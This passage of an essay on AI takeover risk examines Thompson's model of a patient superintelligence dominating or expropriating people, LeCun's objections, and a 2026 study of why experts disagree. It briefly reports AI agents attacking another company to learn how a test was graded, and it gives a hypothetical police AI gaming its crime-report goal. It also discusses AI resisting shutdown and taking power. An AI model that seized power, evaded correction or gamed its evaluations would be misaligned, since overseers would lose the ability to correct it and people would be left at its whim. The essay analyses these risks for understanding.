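If S is 100, T is 30 and s is 10, the AI spares people when δ is at least 0.78. If δ is 0.9, taxing people forever is worth 300 to the AI, and taking everything is worth 190. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient because it could back itself up and would have no natural lifespan.

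The most important assumption is that T is larger than s, meaning that people who keep working are worth more to the AI than whatever it would get without them. If the AI could replace them with robots that produced 50 a year from the same land, then with a δ of 0.9, taking everything would be worth 550 to it, while taxing people would still be worth only 300. Patience would no longer protect people, because a more patient AI would have even more reason to replace them.

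Thompson's reply relies on *comparative advantage*. Even if an AI were better than people at producing zinc, it might use its computing power for something harder and leave the zinc to them. Comparative advantage can make trade worthwhile, but it doesn't guarantee that people's work is worth the land and energy they use. Horses could still pull ploughs after farmers bought tractors, yet the number of horses and mules in the United States fell from roughly 26 million around 1915 to about 3 million in 1960.

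Other steps in Thompson's argument also depend on assumptions. Moving to a rival AI's area helps people only if the rival takes less from them. Thompson assumes it would, perhaps because it needs less zinc or is more benevolent. Refusing to produce works only if the AI can't force people to work. Thompson discusses slavery separately, arguing that a patient owner would feed and educate its slaves and give them medical care if this made them more productive.

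If the superintelligence needed nothing from people, it might still harm them by polluting the air or using up their water. Thompson suggests people could pay it to stop. But it is hard to see what they could offer a system that has no use for anything they have, or how they could enforce the deal.

Some researchers want to build AI systems that care only about the near future, because such systems would have less reason to gather power or resist shutdown. Thompson warns that, under the model, a short-sighted system that became powerful anyway would be the kind most likely to take everything. Whether the proposal is good therefore depends on how much it reduces the system's chance of becoming powerful.

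Thompson's argument is a good reason not to assume that a powerful, misaligned AI would kill everyone, but it is no reason to think that people could correct one. After the first step, people can't punish or overrule the AI, and by the third, Thompson says, they are at its whim. By Bales's definitions, they would suffer domination even if the AI left them enough to live on.

### LeCun and the drive to dominate

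Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks people who fear an AI takeover confuse intelligence with a wish to dominate. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argue that humans and other social animals compete for rank because evolution favoured those that did. They see no reason to expect AI, which did not evolve this way, to want power merely because it is intelligent. LeCun has also said that the cleverest people are usually not the ones who seek to rule.

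This is a good reply to anyone who assumes that intelligence brings ambition, but instrumental convergence doesn't depend on that assumption, as the coffee-fetching machine shows. Developers also design much less of an AI system's behaviour than the contrast with evolution suggests. They choose how to train it, but OpenAI didn't set out to build agents that would attack another company to learn how a test was graded. And because modern systems learn from text written by people, they could pick up habits of rivalry without having evolved them.

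In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), LeCun proposes hard-wiring a system's basic goals so that training can't alter them. This would keep a bad goal in place as well as a good one. If engineers hard-wired a police system to reduce reported crimes, and it learned to discourage people from reporting them, retraining wouldn't remove the goal. The engineers would have to rebuild that part of the system, which they could do only while they still had access to it.

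### Which premises the two sides dispute

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to break down the arguments about AI risk made on 491 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, released between 2018 and March 2026. On existential risk, they found 87 optimistic conclusions and 106 pessimistic ones. They paired each optimistic conclusion with each pessimistic one by a different speaker and identified the root disagreements, the ones that would remain even if the speakers settled all the others.

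LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy both regard human extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether people and friendly AI systems could recover from a serious failure. LeCun expects everyone to have an AI assistant that blocks manipulative AI systems as a spam filter blocks junk mail, and he expects breakthroughs to spread too fast for anyone to keep a decisive lead. Yampolskiy compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine, because extremely complex software would have to run for a century or more without a single bug.

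Across all the pairs that disagreed about existential risk, causes and forecasts accounted for about two thirds of the root disagreements:

| Kind of premise | Share of all premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Causal (what leads to what) | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecast | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Current or past fact | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Value judgment | 16.6% | 11.1% |

Speakers often leave their values unstated, so the language models had to infer many of them and may have missed some conflicts. Podcast guests are also a small and unusual group. However, Koçak and colleagues note a similar result from an earlier project that brought opposing experts together for months. Those experts disagreed mainly about causes and forecasts, and they barely moved closer to agreement.

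The sceptics in this section also dispute different parts of the loss-of-control argument. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI will become more capable but deny that it must gain power (the first premise) or that correction must fall behind (the fourth). LeCun also rejects the fourth premise, and the added premise that capable systems will be misaligned and act accordingly. Hanson and Drexler mainly doubt that any system could get beyond the reach of all the others, as the power-seeking version of the fifth premise requires. Thompson could accept all these premises and questions only how badly people would fare afterwards.

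Some of the forecasts are specific enough to test soon. ABC News reports that in September 2026 Dario Amodei warned that, without more work on safeguards, AI agents acting together might gain control of the internet within six to twelve months. When Narayanan and Kapoor were asked in 2025 what 2027 would look like, they answered in the follow-up to their essay, "pretty much like the world in 2025". If 2027 does turn out that way, their prediction will have been correct, but Amodei could say that the safeguards worked. Detailed records of what the safeguards blocked would help show who was right.
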